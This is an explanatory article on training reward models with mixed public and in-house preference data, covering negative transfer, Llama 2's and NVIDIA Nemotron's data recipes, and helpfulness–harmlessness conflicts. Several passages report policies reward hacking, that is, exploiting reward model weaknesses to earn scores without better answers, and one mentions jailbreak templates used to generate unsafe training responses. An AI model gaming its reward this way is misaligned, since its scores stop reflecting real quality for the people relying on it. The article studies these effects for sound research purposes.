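# Mixing public and in-house preference data in reward model training: when it helps and when it hurts

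## Reward models, preference data and negative transfer

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, although most people can pick the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains another language model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly.

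Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Large developers collect pairs for their own use (in-house data, usually unpublished). They can also download pairs that others have released (public data), such as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Many developers combine both in one training set. Adding public data may improve the reward model or make it worse, and machine-learning researchers call the harm negative transfer. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta saw no negative transfer when it built its Llama 2 chat models, but it published no comparison to show this.

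### From comparisons to a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. Training then works on one pair at a time. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

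The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ of the score difference is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31, and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gives to the rejected response, so the gradient is more than twice as large for the badly ranked pair (0.69) as for the well-ranked one (0.31).

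The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If three in-house labels put response A above response B and one public label puts B above A, the total loss is lowest where σ of the difference equals 0.75, which is a score gap of 1.10. The model still ranks A above B, but with less confidence. With two labels on each side, the best gap is zero, and the model no longer learns the in-house preference. Real datasets seldom share an identical pair, but a reward model generalises from similar ones, so conflicting labels have roughly the same effect across a whole mixture.

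Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used these scores to train a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generated responses to prompts from their comparison data, and the reward for each response was its score minus a small penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point. A reward model can also be used without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

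The reward model has to rank text that no labeller compared, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to earn reward for something other than quality.

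### Where preference pairs come from

Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, through a chat window. A crowdworker, hired through Mechanical Turk or Upwork, wrote a message to a language model (mostly ones with 52 billion parameters) and got two replies. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from it, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Helpfulness and harmlessness were separate jobs. In the helpfulness job, workers asked for help with any text task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness job, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). They might ask for help with a bank robbery or bait the model into toxic language, and they picked the *more harmful* reply. Red-teaming conversations therefore tend to get worse from turn to turn, while helpfulness conversations get better. For training, the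 reply that the red-teaming worker passed over is labelled as the preferred one.

The team gave workers little instruction about what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that variety would make up for looser checking. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of a sample. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest possible preference and treated the rest alike. The core dataset has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, all of responses from an early model. Later rounds, with better models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness ones. A developer who uses the harmlessness data today is therefore training almost entirely on an early model's replies to people who were trying to elicit harmful responses.

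Some other public datasets use web votes as preference labels. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two Reddit replies to the same post, and Stack Exchange data pairs answers to the same technical question. People wrote these responses, and the voters had no labelling guidelines. Meta counted over a million Stack Exchange comparisons among its public sources, compared with about 166,000 from Anthropic. In other datasets, such as the popular UltraFeedback, a language model judges the responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that UltraFeedback pairs are usually made by matching the highest-rated of several responses with a random lower-rated one. Datasets also differ in how difficult their pairs are to judge. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured the similarity of the two responses in each pair and found many more near-matches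 in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback.

A developer with its own labellers may still want public preference data because it saves money and time. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. Meta bootstrapped its reward models by starting them on public data while its own annotation was still under way. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) provides some evidence that such a head start helps. Reward models that had first trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits needed fewer pairs in a later round on a small target dataset, even where the two had no obvious similarity. However, those models trained on the datasets in sequence, so the result does not settle what happens when a developer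 pools all its data.

The last reason is breadth. In-house pairs cover the prompts that a developer thought to collect, and Meta kept public data in its mixture partly hoping that a wider range would leave fewer weak spots in the reward model for the policy to exploit. But *Llama 2* also acknowledges that the reward model needs to learn preferences among Llama 2-Chat's own outputs, not those of *any* model. Lambert calls data from the current family of models "on-policy" and considers it particularly important for RLHF, but public pairs are almost never on-policy for the developer who downloads them.

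### Negative transfer as a measured difference

The idea of negative transfer is older than chatbots. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) traces it to experiments by Rosenstein and colleagues, who found that learning from one task can hinder another if the two are too dissimilar. For years it remained a loose description, until Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formula: the error on the target task after training on both sources, minus the error after training on the target data alone. In terms of accuracy the order reverses:

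negative transfer = accuracy(in-house only) − accuracy(in-house + public).

Negative transfer is a reward model's accuracy when trained on in-house data alone minus its accuracy when public data are added, with both measured on the same target test. A positive result means that adding the public data reduced accuracy. If the model ranks 66% of test pairs correctly with in-house data alone and 64% with the public data added, the negative transfer is 2 points.

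Wang and colleagues insist on using the same training algorithm with and without the source data, since otherwise a difference between algorithms could be mistaken for an effect of the data. They also argue that whether source data helps depends on how much target data there is. When there is very little, almost any related source improves on the weak model one could train without it, but when there is plenty, even a slightly different source can hurt. Public data that helped a reward model when a developer had 5,000 in-house pairs may therefore hurt it once there are a million, and a test run at 5,000 pairs will not reveal this.

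Much confusion comes from mixing up two experimental designs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 in-house pairs. In an adding design, it compares a reward model trained on all 100,000 with one trained on the same pairs plus 50,000 public pairs. Only the public pairs differ, so if accuracy falls, they interfered. In a swapping design, the total stays fixed, and the developer compares a model trained on the 100,000 in-house pairs with one trained on 50,000 in-house and 50,000 public pairs. This also removes half the in-house data, so accuracy can fall even when the public pairs help. For example, if accuracy is 64% with the full in-house set, 63% with the mixture and 62% with 50,000 in-house pairs alone, the public data raised accuracy by one point, and the loss relative to the full set came from the missing in-house pairs.

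Of the four public datasets that Shen and colleagues studied, the one that benefited most from size gained 2.4 to 4.7% in accuracy per doubling, and they cite an earlier estimate of 1.1% for summarisation data. Halving an in-house set could therefore lower accuracy by anywhere from one point to several, which is about the size of effect that people hope to detect.

Swapping still suits a developer with a fixed training budget. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) uses it this way, with different data mixtures of 10,000 pairs each. A gain under swapping can also be convincing evidence that mixing helps. Bai and colleagues compared a policy whose reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons from their early model with one whose reward model was trained on about 15,000 from each of three stages of the project. Crowdworkers preferred the policy from the mixture,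 even though its reward model had two thirds less of the original data. A loss under swapping is much harder to interpret unless the experimenter also trains on the reduced in-house set alone. *OpenGenAlign* (2025) adds data instead, but it starts from 50,000 public pairs and mixes in its own new dataset, whereas most developers are concerned with adding public data to their own.

### Which test, and how precise

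The formula does not specify the target test, and the choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether mixing data helps or hurts. The most direct choice is a set of in-house pairs held out from training. Meta, for example, set aside 1,000 pairs from every batch of annotation. Because such a test matches the developer's prompts, models and labelling rules, it can miss a reward model's improvement on unfamiliar prompts.

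Public benchmarks such as RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, test reward models more broadly than held-out pairs from the training source do. They measure how often a reward model ranks the right response first. Most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts have four responses each, so guessing scores 25% on those prompts. Shen and colleagues found that adding training data from the same source raised accuracy on held-out pairs from that source, but often did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them.

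Developers ultimately care about the trained policy. *Llama 2* assumed that, other things being equal, a better reward model would translate directly into a better chat model. Later work makes that assumption hard to defend. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark and results in best-of-N sampling. They also used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models. Among the reward models that suited the training set-up, those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 led to much the same result. Policies did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy or had trained on different prompts, whatever its benchmark score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but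 that the top-scoring reward model did not always produce the best one.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy against each of two reward models that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising. Both were generative reward models, which write out a judgement before they choose, so the result may not fully apply to scalar reward models. Still, it shows that unchanged reward model accuracy does not rule out harm to the trained policy.

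Measured accuracy is also noisy because a test set is a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). Meta's safety reward model ranked 64.5% of the company's safety pairs correctly, so 64% is a realistic accuracy. At that accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61 to 67%.

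The difference between two reward models' accuracies carries the uncertainty of both. If each model had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points. Testing both on the same pairs reduces it, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on a very large number of model comparisons: the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single accuracy. Here that is 1.5 points, so a drop has to reach 3 points to be distinguished from chance. Two reward models that share most of their training data may well agree more often than the rule implies. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the pairs, the standard error falls to 1 point.

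A test on 1,000 pairs therefore cannot reliably detect a true loss of 1 point. By Wang's rule, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 18,000 pairs. These figures are optimistic for dialogue data, where several pairs come from the same conversation and are not independent. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large. The formula also leaves out random variation between training runs, which a developer can estimate only by training each reward model several times. A team that sees no difference at all on one batch of 1,000 held-out pairs has ruled out a loss of more than about 3 points, and Meta's pooled batches would have allowed a more sensitive test.

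## How Llama 2 and later models combined public and in-house data

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone can download. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta listed every preference dataset in its mixture with its size and described two recipes for combining them. The recipes NVIDIA published in 2025 and 2026 for its Nemotron models use far fewer preference pairs and select some of them by licence.

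### The data behind Llama 2

*Llama 2* lists one in-house collection and seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (helpfulness and safety) | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 234 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 240 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 88 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 139 |
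| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 46 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 110 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 189 |

The public pairs add up to 1,502,812, slightly more than Meta's own. Stack Exchange supplies 69% of them, so most of the public data consists of votes on technical answers. One of OpenAI's two datasets compares summaries, and the other compares answers researched on the web. Synthetic GPT-J consists of machine-generated pairs. Anthropic Harmless, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, is the only public dataset about avoiding harm and makes up less than 3% of the public total.

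Meta's pairs make up a larger share of the data, about two thirds, when it is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Meta's examples average 799 tokens, against 440 for Stack Exchange and 153 for Anthropic Harmless. The public examples also differ from Meta's in form. Five of the seven public datasets have a single turn, and the responses in Anthropic Harmless are on average a fifth as long as Meta's. A reward model could probably distinguish Anthropic's red-teaming pairs from Meta's by length and style alone, which may limit how much conflicting labels interfere with each other.

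Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different variants of the model. They also rated how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Like Anthropic, Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgments separately, but it gave annotators specific guidelines for each. The safety work focused on adversarial prompts, and annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the chosen response was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

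Meta collected the in-house pairs in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 pairs in the first to 249,356 in the last. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of responses from the latest Llama 2-Chat models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model's responses start to differ from those in the reward model's training data. In-house pairs rose from 0.4% of all Meta's preference data after the first batch to 16% after the seventh and just under half by the end. The pairs also became harder to judge as the chat models improved, and annotators rated a growing share of them as near-ties.

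### Two reward models, two recipes

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims can conflict, and combined their scores only when training the policy. It initialized each reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model so that it would have the same knowledge as the policy. Meta trained each for a single pass over its data, since longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

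The loss was the pairwise one, with a margin m that depends on the annotator's rating:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m ).

In the smaller of the two settings Meta tried, the margin m is 1 for "significantly better" pairs, 2/3 and then 1/3 for weaker preferences, and 0 for near-ties. In the earlier example, where the scores differ by 0.8, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80 and the gradient from 0.31 to 0.55. The model therefore keeps learning from strongly preferred pairs after it has ranked them correctly.

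The margin could matter for mixing because public pairs do not carry Meta's four-point ratings. If Meta gave public pairs a margin of zero, an in-house pair with a strong preference produced a larger gradient than a public pair with the same score difference. The margin would then have given in-house data modestly more weight in the loss, on top of whatever mixing ratio Meta chose.

Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness pairs, combined with "an equal parts of the remaining data", which it sampled uniformly from its safety pairs and the public datasets. This wording makes the mixing ratio unclear, because it could mean that Meta added as many pairs as there were helpfulness pairs, or that the added data had equal numbers of safety and public pairs.

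The share of public data in the helpfulness model's training set depends heavily on which quantities Meta matched. Meta's data tables give only a combined count for helpfulness and safety, so this example assumes 1.2 million in-house helpfulness pairs and 200,000 safety pairs. If Meta added as many other pairs as it had helpfulness pairs, it drew 1.2 million from a pool of 1.7 million safety and public pairs, most of them public, and public data formed about 44% of the training set. If Meta instead added equal numbers of safety and public pairs, it could have added at most 200,000 of each, and the public share was at most 12.5%.

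The word "uniformly" is also ambiguous here. If every pair was equally likely to be selected, Stack Exchange made up 69% of the public portion and Anthropic Harmless 3%. If Meta drew equally from every dataset, each supplied about a seventh, or less if it was too small. A developer copying the recipe has to guess at both points.

The data mix for the safety reward model is clearer. Meta combined all its safety pairs and all of Anthropic Harmless with helpfulness pairs from its own and public sources, in a 90/10 ratio. Under the same assumed split, this gives about 244,000 safety pairs and 27,000 helpfulness pairs. Anthropic Harmless would be 16% of the training set, although it is a tiny part of the public data. Any Stack Exchange pairs would be in the 10% made up of helpfulness pairs.

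Meta found the 10% of helpfulness data "especially beneficial" for accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe, but it gave no figure for the gain. An improvement there makes sense because annotators presumably chose the more helpful of two safe responses, and models learn that preference poorly from red-teaming data. Pairs with two safe responses make up 47% of Meta's safety data, so a gain of 2 points on them would add nearly 1 point to overall accuracy. However, the 10% mixed Meta's own helpfulness pairs with public ones, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the public pairs contributed to the improvement.

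### Accuracy on Meta's tests and on public ones

Meta tested both finished reward models on held-out pairs from its own annotation data and on four public datasets. It also tested three outside models: SteamSHP-XL, the Open Assistant reward model, and GPT-4, which Meta asked to pick the better answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly, with the best of the outside models in the last column.

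| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model | Best outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Safety | 64.5 | 62.8 | 58.1 (GPT-4) |
| Meta Helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 | 58.6 (GPT-4) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 74.7 | 71.0 | 68.4 (Open Assistant) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.4 | 72.0 | 67.7 (Open Assistant) |
| OpenAI Summarize | 71.7 | 75.5 | 71.7 (Open Assistant) |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 65.2 | 80.0 | 75.7 (SteamSHP-XL) |

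The safety model scores 10 points higher on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs than on Meta's safety pairs, where its accuracy is 64.5%. Meta's test consists largely of pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe, and these are hard to rank. According to an appendix, the model ranked 94.3% of Meta's pairs correctly when only the chosen response was safe, but 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. The 10-point gap therefore does not show that the model learned Anthropic's standard better than Meta's.

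The helpfulness model comes within 2 points of the safety model on Meta Safety and within 4 points on Anthropic Harmless, but the safety model trails by almost 17 points on Anthropic Helpful. The recipes may explain part of this asymmetry, since the helpfulness model was trained on a sample of safety data that may have been large, while the safety model's training mix contained only 10% helpfulness data. But the two models differ in so much of their training data that comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of any one source.

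Accuracy also depends on how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs correctly, but only 54.7% of the near-ties. The safety model's accuracy on the safety test fell from 94.3% to 55.3% between the same two categories. Meta considers accuracy on the clearest pairs most important for improving the policy.

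An average can therefore hide the harm a developer should worry about most. Suppose adding public data lowered the safety model's accuracy by 3 points on pairs where only one response is safe. These pairs make up 18% of the safety data, so overall accuracy would fall by only about half a point, which might well be mistaken for noise. A useful test of negative transfer would report accuracy on these pairs separately.

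### Does the evidence support "no negative transfer"?

Meta kept the public data in the mixture after collecting its own preference pairs because it did "not observe negative transfer from the open-source preference datasets". It also thought the extra variety might help the reward model generalise and prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers.

Meta published no accuracy for a reward model trained only on in-house pairs. It trained both of its models in the comparison on mixtures of public and in-house data. The outside models were not trained on Meta's pairs, and they also differ from Meta's models in architecture. SteamSHP-XL is based on a version of Google's T5 and the Open Assistant model on Microsoft's DeBERTa, while GPT-4 had no special training for the task. Meta's models outperformed them on Meta's own tests, which suggests that in-house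 data is valuable for judging in-house responses. The comparison doesn't show whether the public data did any harm.

In the appendices, Meta reports two experiments that train a reward model with and without one component, but in neither case is that component the public data. Adding the smaller margin raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Adding a loss term that teaches the safety model to recognise unsafe responses raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%. Meta was evidently willing to publish differences of less than a point, and could easily have added a row to either table for a reward model trained without public data. A further experiment tested the effect of the amount of safety data used in RLHF, but not the effect of its source. As the amount increased from none to all of the data, the chat model grew more cautious.

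Meta also trained a reward model on public data alone and used it to check whether the policy was learning to score higher on the in-house reward models without improving. The two sets of scores did not diverge, which is mild evidence that public preferences and Meta's own roughly agreed on Llama 2-Chat's responses. But some agreement was to be expected, because the in-house reward models were trained partly on public data. Meta did not report the public-only model's accuracy, which in any case could not replace the missing figure for a model trained only on in-house data.

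The effect of public data also depends on how much in-house data there is, and Meta's in-house set grew from a few thousand pairs to 1.4 million. A good result in the early weeks would therefore be weak evidence about the final mixture. The paper does not specify when Meta tested the effect of public data, which test set it used, or how small a drop in performance it could have detected.

Meta's mixing recipes are a reason for some caution about the claim of no negative transfer. Meta chose them "after extensive experimentation", and neither one pools all the data. The safety model is trained with a small, fixed share of helpfulness data, and the helpfulness model with a sample of the remaining data. If Meta rejected other mixtures because they did worse, then some ways of adding data were harmful relative to the chosen one, and the claim covers only the mixtures Meta kept.

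Meta decided against public data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of the same project in which the model learned to imitate example answers. It set aside millions of third-party examples and used a smaller number from its own vendors. Results "notably improved", according to the paper, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. Reward modelling is different because a mediocre answer can still be useful as one half of a comparison. But the decision shows that Meta was willing to discard public data, which makes its claim about preference pairs slightly more credible.

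Readers can treat the claim as some informal evidence, since it comes from a team that ran many experiments and had no obvious reason to keep harmful data. It does not rule out a loss of a point or two. It also does not establish a benefit, since Meta wrote only that public data *could* improve generalisation. The developers of Baichuan 2, a Chinese model from the same year, came to the opposite view and trained their reward model only on responses from their own model family.

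### NVIDIA's smaller mixtures

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, released in December 2025, describes a scalar reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, about a thirty-sixth of what Meta had available. Of these, 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another 36,000 came from HelpSteer3, after NVIDIA removed the pairs that annotators judged to be about equally good. NVIDIA generated the remaining pairs, roughly 36,000, for the purpose.

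NVIDIA describes the mixture as open-source and in-house data, but the open-source data is also NVIDIA's own. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, comes from NVIDIA, as does HelpSteer2. Anyone can download these pairs, but NVIDIA set the standards for collecting them. The mixture therefore resembles two generations of in-house data more than Meta's combination of its own pairs with Reddit votes and a competitor's red-teaming data. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would be little evidence about the risk of adding labels collected by another organization.

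Unusually, the bad response in each generated pair comes from a stronger language model than the good one. To get a bad response that is not obviously bad, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompt to be slightly off-topic, and an updated version of DeepSeek-V3 then answered the rewritten prompt. For example, if the original prompt asked how to keep fresh basil from wilting, the rewritten one might ask how to dry it. A fluent answer about drying becomes the rejected response to the original prompt, and the original DeepSeek-V3's answer to that prompt becomes the chosen one.

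Such pairs presumably stop a reward model from simply favouring the more polished writer. NVIDIA labels each pair according to how it was made, without an annotator comparing the two responses. It checked samples of the rewritten prompts by hand and with a language model as judge. It also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work.

NVIDIA wrote that it added the generated pairs to improve its final blend, but it did not publish results for a reward model trained without them. Its ablations varied the underlying language model, and accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 95.2% with a 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style and less on its overall quality. Because datasets differ in style, a mixture that makes a small reward model less accurate might do less damage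 to a large one.

One of these comparisons comes close to testing the effect of added data. NVIDIA started from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million diverse preference pairs, and trained it further on NVIDIA's own mixture. WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the reward model that started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model caught up and finished slightly ahead, at 95.2% against 94.1%. The gap was wider on the benchmark's hard chat questions, at 89.7% against 86.4%. Outside preference data again helped early on, but here too the datasets were used one after the other rather than mixed, and WorldPM and the ordinary model differed in more than preference training.

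NVIDIA found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. It therefore took its RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data, leaving out mathematics and competitive programming. With this approach, adding a public dataset can widen the range of prompts the policy trains on, as well as change how the reward model scores responses.

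### The Nemotron 3 blend and its successors

NVIDIA used a different blend for Nemotron 3 Nano, another small model released in December 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the blend as a combination of HelpSteer3, votes from LMArena and synthetic safety pairs. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. NVIDIA used only a "commercially-friendly" subset of a dataset of about 140,000 of these votes. FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, a hosting page that reproduces NVIDIA's description of the reward model, gives the criterion as "commercial-friendly models only".

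The filter therefore screens data by which models wrote the responses. Some AI companies forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models, so a vote between two such responses may pose legal problems even if the vote itself is free to use. If the filter removes responses from leading commercial models, the reward model learns from a different range of writing than the original voters saw.

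To make the safety pairs, NVIDIA had five open models respond to harmful and harmless prompts from public collections. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response is a safe one, such as a refusal or, when someone mentions self-harm, a reply that points to a helpline. The rejected response is an unsafe one, which NVIDIA obtained either with jailbreak templates (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) or by asking directly and keeping whatever a safety classifier flagged as harmful. For a harmless prompt, the chosen response is an ordinary answer that passed the classifier, and the rejected one is a needless refusal, which NVIDIA produced with a template that leads the model to refuse. NVIDIA then filtered the responses and picked one pair per prompt at random.

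The pairs in Anthropic Harmless come from people trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they include few examples in which refusing is the mistake. NVIDIA's blend deliberately includes such examples so that the reward model does not learn to reward refusal everywhere. The blend also uses public data only for its prompts. The responses and labels are NVIDIA's own, which avoids importing another developer's judgements about what counts as harmful. However, every label depends on templates and a classifier, and the classifier's mistakes could pass straight into the reward model.

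The Nemotron 3 reward model is generative. It reads two responses, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as its scores and ranking move away from the labels. If the labels are 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, and the model answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, it loses one point for the first score and one for the ranking. Every pair in the mixture needs labels on these scales, whereas the pairwise loss requires only a record of which response people preferred. A developer who wants to add plain public votes must first convert them to these scales.

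Yang and colleagues then used the same data and reward model training method for Nemotron-Cascade 2. The reuse shows that another NVIDIA team found the blend usable, but they did not vary the data, so their results do not show which parts of it were useful. Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 started from the same pretrained model and shared this preference data. Yet on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, Yang and colleagues report 83.5 for their model and 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano. The gap of about 16 points came from other differences in training, including changes to the RLHF stage. An effect of the preference mixture would be easy to miss among these differences, so it is risky to judge a mixture by the finished policy.

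Later versions went back to collecting more data. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* describes an updated reward model and lists additional chat and safety pairs alongside HelpSteer3 and the filtered arena votes. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA combined HelpSteer3 and the arena votes with "more recently collected human preference data". This resembles Meta's combination of new in-house annotation and public pairs in 2023, but the description doesn't give the size of the new collection or compare results with and without it.

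NVIDIA enlarged both its reward model and the training data partly for the same reason Meta had kept its public pairs, which was to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was small. Because NVIDIA made both changes together, any resulting improvement cannot be credited to the extra data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the newest of these reports, describes a training blend similar to Ultra's with newly collected preference data added.

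### Size, sources and licences

| Recipe | Downloadable preference pairs | In-house pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* (2023) | Seven outside datasets, 1.5 million pairs | 1.4 million human comparisons |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, 46,000 pairs | About 36,000 generated pairs |
| Yang and colleagues (2026), with the Nemotron 3 Nano blend | HelpSteer3 and filtered arena votes | Synthetic safety pairs |
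| *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) | HelpSteer3 and filtered arena votes | Recent human comparisons |

The most obvious change is that the newer mixtures are much smaller. Even before any filtering, HelpSteer3 and the arena dataset together contain fewer than 200,000 pairs, while Meta's pool had 1.5 million public pairs. The newer reward models also start from far more capable language models, which may need fewer examples. NVIDIA did not train one on a mixture like Meta's for comparison, so it is unclear from these recipes whether small, careful mixtures work better than large, messy ones.

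NVIDIA also dropped Stack Exchange, Reddit, the summarisation data and HH-RLHF from its lists. It replaced them with pairs that compare responses from recent chat models, which are closer to what a current policy writes. Synthetic pairs cover cases the other data lacks, such as needless refusals. HelpSteer3 has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution, and the arena votes had to pass NVIDIA's commercial filter. Meta, by contrast, does not mention licences in its account of how it composed its reward data.

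None of these descriptions of reward model training compares results with and without one data source while keeping everything else unchanged, a comparison Meta also omitted. NVIDIA reports that its generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano improved steadily on two public benchmarks and an internal test during training, but those results are for the whole blend. The Nemotron recipes are evidence of what a large developer considers worth using in 2026, but they don't show whether each data source helps.

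Some developers now use an existing reward model instead of training their own, so they don't have to decide whether to mix public and in-house preference data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is publicly available. Its RLHF stage uses the prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, but not the responses or preference labels. The policy writes new responses to these prompts, and the Skywork model scores them.

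## Conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness data

Two preference datasets conflict when their labels favour opposite behaviour. Most research on this problem uses HH-RLHF, which contains such a conflict because one part ranks responses by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. A developer who adds the harmlessness part to in-house helpfulness pairs introduces the same conflict.

### One score for two standards

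Suppose someone asks how to open a door lock without the key, and a language model writes two responses, one giving instructions and one refusing. In a red-teaming conversation about burglary, an annotator judging harmlessness prefers the refusal. In a conversation with someone locked out of their own shed, an annotator judging helpfulness prefers the instructions. The reward model's input includes the conversation and the response, but not which standard the annotator applied. To rank both pairs correctly, the model has to infer from the conversation whether the request is harmful and score the refusal accordingly.

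If the reward model could not tell the two requests apart, it would have to give both the same score gap. With 70% helpfulness pairs and 30% harmlessness pairs, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85 in favour of the instructions. The model would then rank all the helpfulness pairs correctly and all the harmlessness pairs wrongly.

Most requests contain some evidence of intent, and Bayes' rule shows how that evidence combines with the mixing ratio:

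odds that a request is harmful = strength of evidence × (harmlessness pairs / helpfulness pairs).

The strength of evidence is how many times more common the request's wording is in red-teaming conversations than in ordinary ones. If it is 100 times as common, the odds that the request comes from red-teaming are 43 to 1 when harmlessness pairs make up 30% of the data and 100 to 1 when they make up 50%, so the refusal should score higher in both cases. If it is only 1.5 times as common, the odds are 0.64 to 1 with a 30% share and 1.5 to 1 with a 50% share, so the response that gives instructions should score higher in the first case and the refusal in the second. The mixing ratio should therefore matter mostly for ambiguous requests, and matter less for a reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of request well.

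Bai and colleagues explain their own results similarly, saying their reward models may first classify a conversation and then apply the standard that fits. In a separate experiment, they used a model's internal activations to measure how far a prompt lay from typical helpfulness prompts. In their largest model, a red-teaming prompt lay further away than a helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten red-teaming examples to compare against, that rose to 94%, while a model with 13 million parameters reached 86%. Larger models seem to separate the two kinds of request more easily.

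### Anthropic's mixing experiments

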